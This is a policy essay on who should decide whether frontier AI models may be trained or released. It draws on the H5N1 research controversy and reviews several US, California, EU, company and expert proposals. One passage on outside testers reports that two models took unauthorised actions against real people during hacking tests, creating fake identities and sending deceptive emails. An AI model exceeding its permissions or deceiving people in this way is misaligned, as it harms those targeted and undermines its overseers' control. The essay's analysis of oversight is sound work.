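Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought the government had steered the board. In a leaked letter, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News. He thought officials wanted a way out of their dilemma more than a careful weighing of the risks, though he did not allege a sinister motive. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect them. Osterholm also called the secret security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard.

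The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had organised the meeting, rejected the charge. Amy Patterson, its associate director for science policy, replied that members had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that NIH could find no comments on it from Osterholm. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported that other members had found the briefing thorough and that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality.

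Neither letter settles the matter. Members may not notice which experts are missing from an agenda they are given. But Osterholm heard the same speakers and still voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, so the differences between the papers evidently also mattered. Even if the staff behaved fairly, the arrangement invited suspicion, because an institute within NIH had paid for both studies and its director took part in the debate as a non-voting member.

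Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought the review had come much too late. She argued in *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014) that someone should have considered the danger when the scientists designed the experiments and again while they carried them out. The viruses already existed when the board met, so its advice could affect who learned how to make them but could do little about the risk of an accident in the laboratories that had them. An AI regulator that considers only release would have the same problem if staff had already spent months using the model to build its successor.

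Ehrlich proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, free to choose what to investigate. An agency that had paid for an experiment would have only a limited role in discussing it. Ehrlich left open whether the government should have to follow the commission's advice, perhaps with a right to appeal to a cabinet member or the National Security Council.

### From advice to control over funding

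The next American rules, a framework that the health department adopted in 2013, applied before the work began. Researchers who wanted federal money to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals needed approval from department officials above the funding agency. The proposal had to meet seven conditions, including that the same virus could plausibly arise in nature and that no safer method could answer the research question. The department could block funding, whereas the biosecurity board had only been able to advise. The agency could still decline to fund a project that the department approved.

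In 2014 government laboratories reported several accidents, including shipments of live anthrax and a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for experiments that could make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous or easier to spread. One group of scientists wanted such work curtailed until someone had measured its risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers can't reliably measure the benefits in advance because many discoveries are unexpected.

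The pause lasted until the health department adopted new rules in December 2017. While it was in force, agency heads could exempt only research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

A broader policy followed in 2024. Epstein criticises it for dropping the condition that the virus could arise naturally. Without that condition, scientists could create a pandemic threat that would otherwise almost certainly never exist. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy.

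All these rules depend mainly on the government's control of research funding. Epstein notes that the 2024 policy did not cover privately funded research, and that extending it would take new regulations or a new law. The same method would have little effect on AI companies, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

### What governments ask of AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

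- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The fourth layer would be a real change at Google, Meta and xAI, whose 2025 safety frameworks gave their boards no vote on particular models. But the committee's job under the accord is to oversee and to make sure problems are fixed, which need not include the power to halt a training run, so the same people could still approve models.

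The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and left open the possibility of turning them into law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

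Trump also said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name members or explain how it would work, the Hindustan Times reported. Five days later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. It is not clear whether the task force replaced the proposed committee or has any power over companies' models.

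The federal government also has a voluntary testing programme. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to develop it, and they presented it to leading companies in August without publishing it. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the tests used to decide this may be secret. Companies can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it, according to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

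Staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model during those 30 days, so the programme would briefly restrict internal deployment too. But officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, so the review would come after most of the work, as it did with the flu papers. A company that disliked the result could still release the model, unless it feared losing government contracts or goodwill.

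California's SB 53 is binding but lets each company choose who decides. A large developer must publish a framework describing its risk reviews and internal governance, and then follow it. A company could comply by giving the decision to a committee, a safety officer or the chief executive alone. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't refuse to approve a model. Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Because of this, Mowshowitz doubts that required risk reports will reveal much about a company that doesn't want them to.

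The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice goes further in dividing responsibility. Companies that sign it are expected to give oversight to a board committee or another independent body, make particular executives responsible for managing the risks, and have another executive, who does not run research or a similar part of the business, monitor how well they do it. The code does not set a voting rule or give the monitoring executive a veto. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing. This power applies to models on the European market, not to training runs outside the EU.

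### A government power to block training

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the American government the power to prevent or discourage companies from deploying any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the power to cover training and internal use as well.

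Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative website, summarises Amodei's plan in detail. A federal agency or government-licensed private organisations would test each new frontier model. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could use "a defined administrative process" to block the model's release, its use inside the company or further training. An agency would also set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could stop any model that passed a threshold without those safeguards, even if the model posed no immediate danger. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for this role.

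The plan also includes a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The agency could lengthen the wait considerably, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety and security. Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary. A legal wait would also bind its American competitors, so Anthropic would not fall behind them by waiting.

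The exceptions would need careful supervision. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can also make it more useful and capable. If companies decided for themselves which experiments counted as safety work, they could continue much of their research during the wait.

The summary does not explain who would hear an appeal. A company can normally challenge a federal agency in court, but the case could easily last longer than the plan to train the model. A small independent panel, like those at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but much faster, could hear appeals within days. The model should stay blocked during the appeal, because a company that won would lose only a little time.

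Several critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to decide instead. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

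Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would support a law that followed it. The only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted, an industry draft from October, would have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm, a restriction the essay rejects. Amodei has promised to make legislation like that proposed in the essay one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's response to the next strong bill will be better evidence of its position than the essay or the draft.

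### A limit that the companies share

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on a level of capability that none of them would exceed until safety research caught up. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every correct token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69.

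OpenAI published its own scores, measured on internal code that the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to giving each correct token a 37 per cent chance, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76 (47 per cent), began to solve open mathematical problems. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be.

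Developers can measure perplexity repeatedly during a training run, which gives it an advantage over the usual tests of dangerous abilities. A shared limit on perplexity could stop the run before there is a finished model to disagree about. Perplexity also reflects gains from better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

But Pachocki acknowledged that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's perplexity was little better than GPT-4's, although it came out almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

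Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. An outside tester could correct for the difference in tokens by measuring the error per character on a secret collection of text, but this would not correct for the difference in training data.

The first limit would apply until companies reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not propose a figure or date for the limit, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also did not specify the milestone or who would verify that a company had reached it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Those gaps matter more than the choice of metric.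 If each company judged its own monitors, the one most confident in them would cross the limit first. Sam Altman endorsed the proposal, but the reports do not mention any other company agreeing to it.

### A national board and a declaration by experts

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the American government took direct control of developing AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks. The paper doesn't argue for or against this, but it recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal authority to approve or refuse important steps, especially training a new model or giving AI systems more permissions.

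Before each stage, the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. Reports of dangerous abilities would go straight to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse points to an American system that, in its first year, cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

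A single government project would end the competition between American companies, so the most optimistic company could no longer decide for the others. But the government would then be both developer and regulator, as NIH was both funder and organiser in the flu case. If the president could dismiss board members for refusing to approve a model, the board's decisions would be binding formally but not in practice.

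Another proposal, from Forethought, would have a panel of experts announce when an "intelligence explosion", a huge acceleration in technology driven by AI, had begun. Technical benchmarks would guide the panel but not bind it. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month after the announcement and to hold an international convention. Delegates would draft treaties on matters such as new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and limits on AI itself. Other countries could take part if they also paused and could prove it, though the United States would probably have the final say.

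The panel would have to make its announcement before any country was so far ahead that it could ignore the others, but late enough for politicians to take it seriously. A reader of the proposal objected that experts might declare an explosion that was not happening, or that everyone might wait for one that never came. Using experts instead of a fixed benchmark reduces the risk of a false alarm, because they can ignore a test that turns out to mean little. The decision would still be hard today because METR, Anthropic and Epoch AI have drawn different conclusions about how much AI is accelerating progress. The proposal does not specify how many experts would have to agree.

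The four plans have different defaults.

| Plan | If nobody reaches a decision | Who could undo a decision to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Government power to block | Training continues, but the compulsory wait still applies | The agency or a court |
| Limit shared by companies | Companies stay below the limit | Any company willing to break the agreement |
| Board of a national project | The next stage does not start | Congress, by changing the law |
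| Declaration by experts | Development continues | The American government, by breaking its promise |

### Objections to outside approval

Some outsiders have the expertise to make these decisions, although many people doubt it and Hot Air argues that nobody outside the leading companies and their associates does. The British government's AI Security Institute is a good example. In July 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. But the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so its testing exposed the public to harm. A regulator with skilled testers would also need someone to approve its most dangerous tests.

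Outside reviewers can also be too close to the companies they review. Hot Air claims that many evaluators share funders and personal connections with Anthropic, so Amodei's plan would let Anthropic's friends judge its competitors. The column relies heavily on insinuation, but shared funding is a reasonable concern. The government could choose and pay the evaluators itself, use several unconnected groups, and exclude anyone with a financial interest, much as Ehrlich proposed excluding agencies that paid for an experiment. It could not easily remove a shared outlook, because most people who can test these models learned how in the same small field.

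The rules might favour large companies in other ways. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers may prefer models the government has tested. The federal programme also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Hot Air, draft legislation that Anthropic circulated would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, while today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. Amodei says his proposals apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. California's threshold of 10²⁶ would fit that aim better, and an agency could raise it as computers improve.

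Secrecy can protect dangerous details, but it also damages trust. In the flu case, Ehrlich thought it had led to inaccurate leaks and ill-informed commentary, which members could not correct because they had sworn to keep the discussions confidential. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, objects that federal testing is "buried inside the national security apparatus". Officials have good reason to hide a test that would teach someone to build a weapon, but much less reason to hide who decides, which models they review and what happens if a model fails. The biosecurity board published its votes and reasons without publishing the disputed methods.

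Governments can also be slow. The board took 14 weeks to get from its first recommendation to its second, and the funding pause lasted more than three years. An agency could save time by starting its review during training, leaving only the last tests for when the model is finished. The law would still have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would reward a company for withholding data and a government for underfunding its testers, while automatic refusal would let the agency block a model without giving a reason. When a disaster would be far worse than a delay, refusal is the better default, provided a named official has to explain the delay and set a new date.

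An official might also reject a model for bad reasons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* itself warns against overly broad regulatory power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the federal testing programme a "de facto licensing regime". A president could use a power to block training against a company whose leaders had criticised the administration, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". Published conditions, written reasons and a fast appeal would make such abuse harder to carry out and easier to expose. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the risk of counterproductive rules. They would start with measures that are useful either way, such as giving the government more information about automated research.

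The last major objection is that American rules would not stop China. Hot Air notes that a Chinese model released in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one public index, and argues that Chinese companies would never admit Western auditors. Public rankings leave out the more capable models that American companies have not released, so they may understate the American lead. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means, such as tighter controls on chips. Forethought likewise expects the leading country to be more than a month ahead, but concedes that its plan might fail if the lead were only a few months.

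If that lead shrank, each company would have a reason to claim that it could no longer wait. The law could let the agency shorten the wait when it had good evidence that a foreign developer was catching up. A single agency with access to intelligence about foreign models would then make that judgement, instead of several companies that would all profit from a shorter wait.
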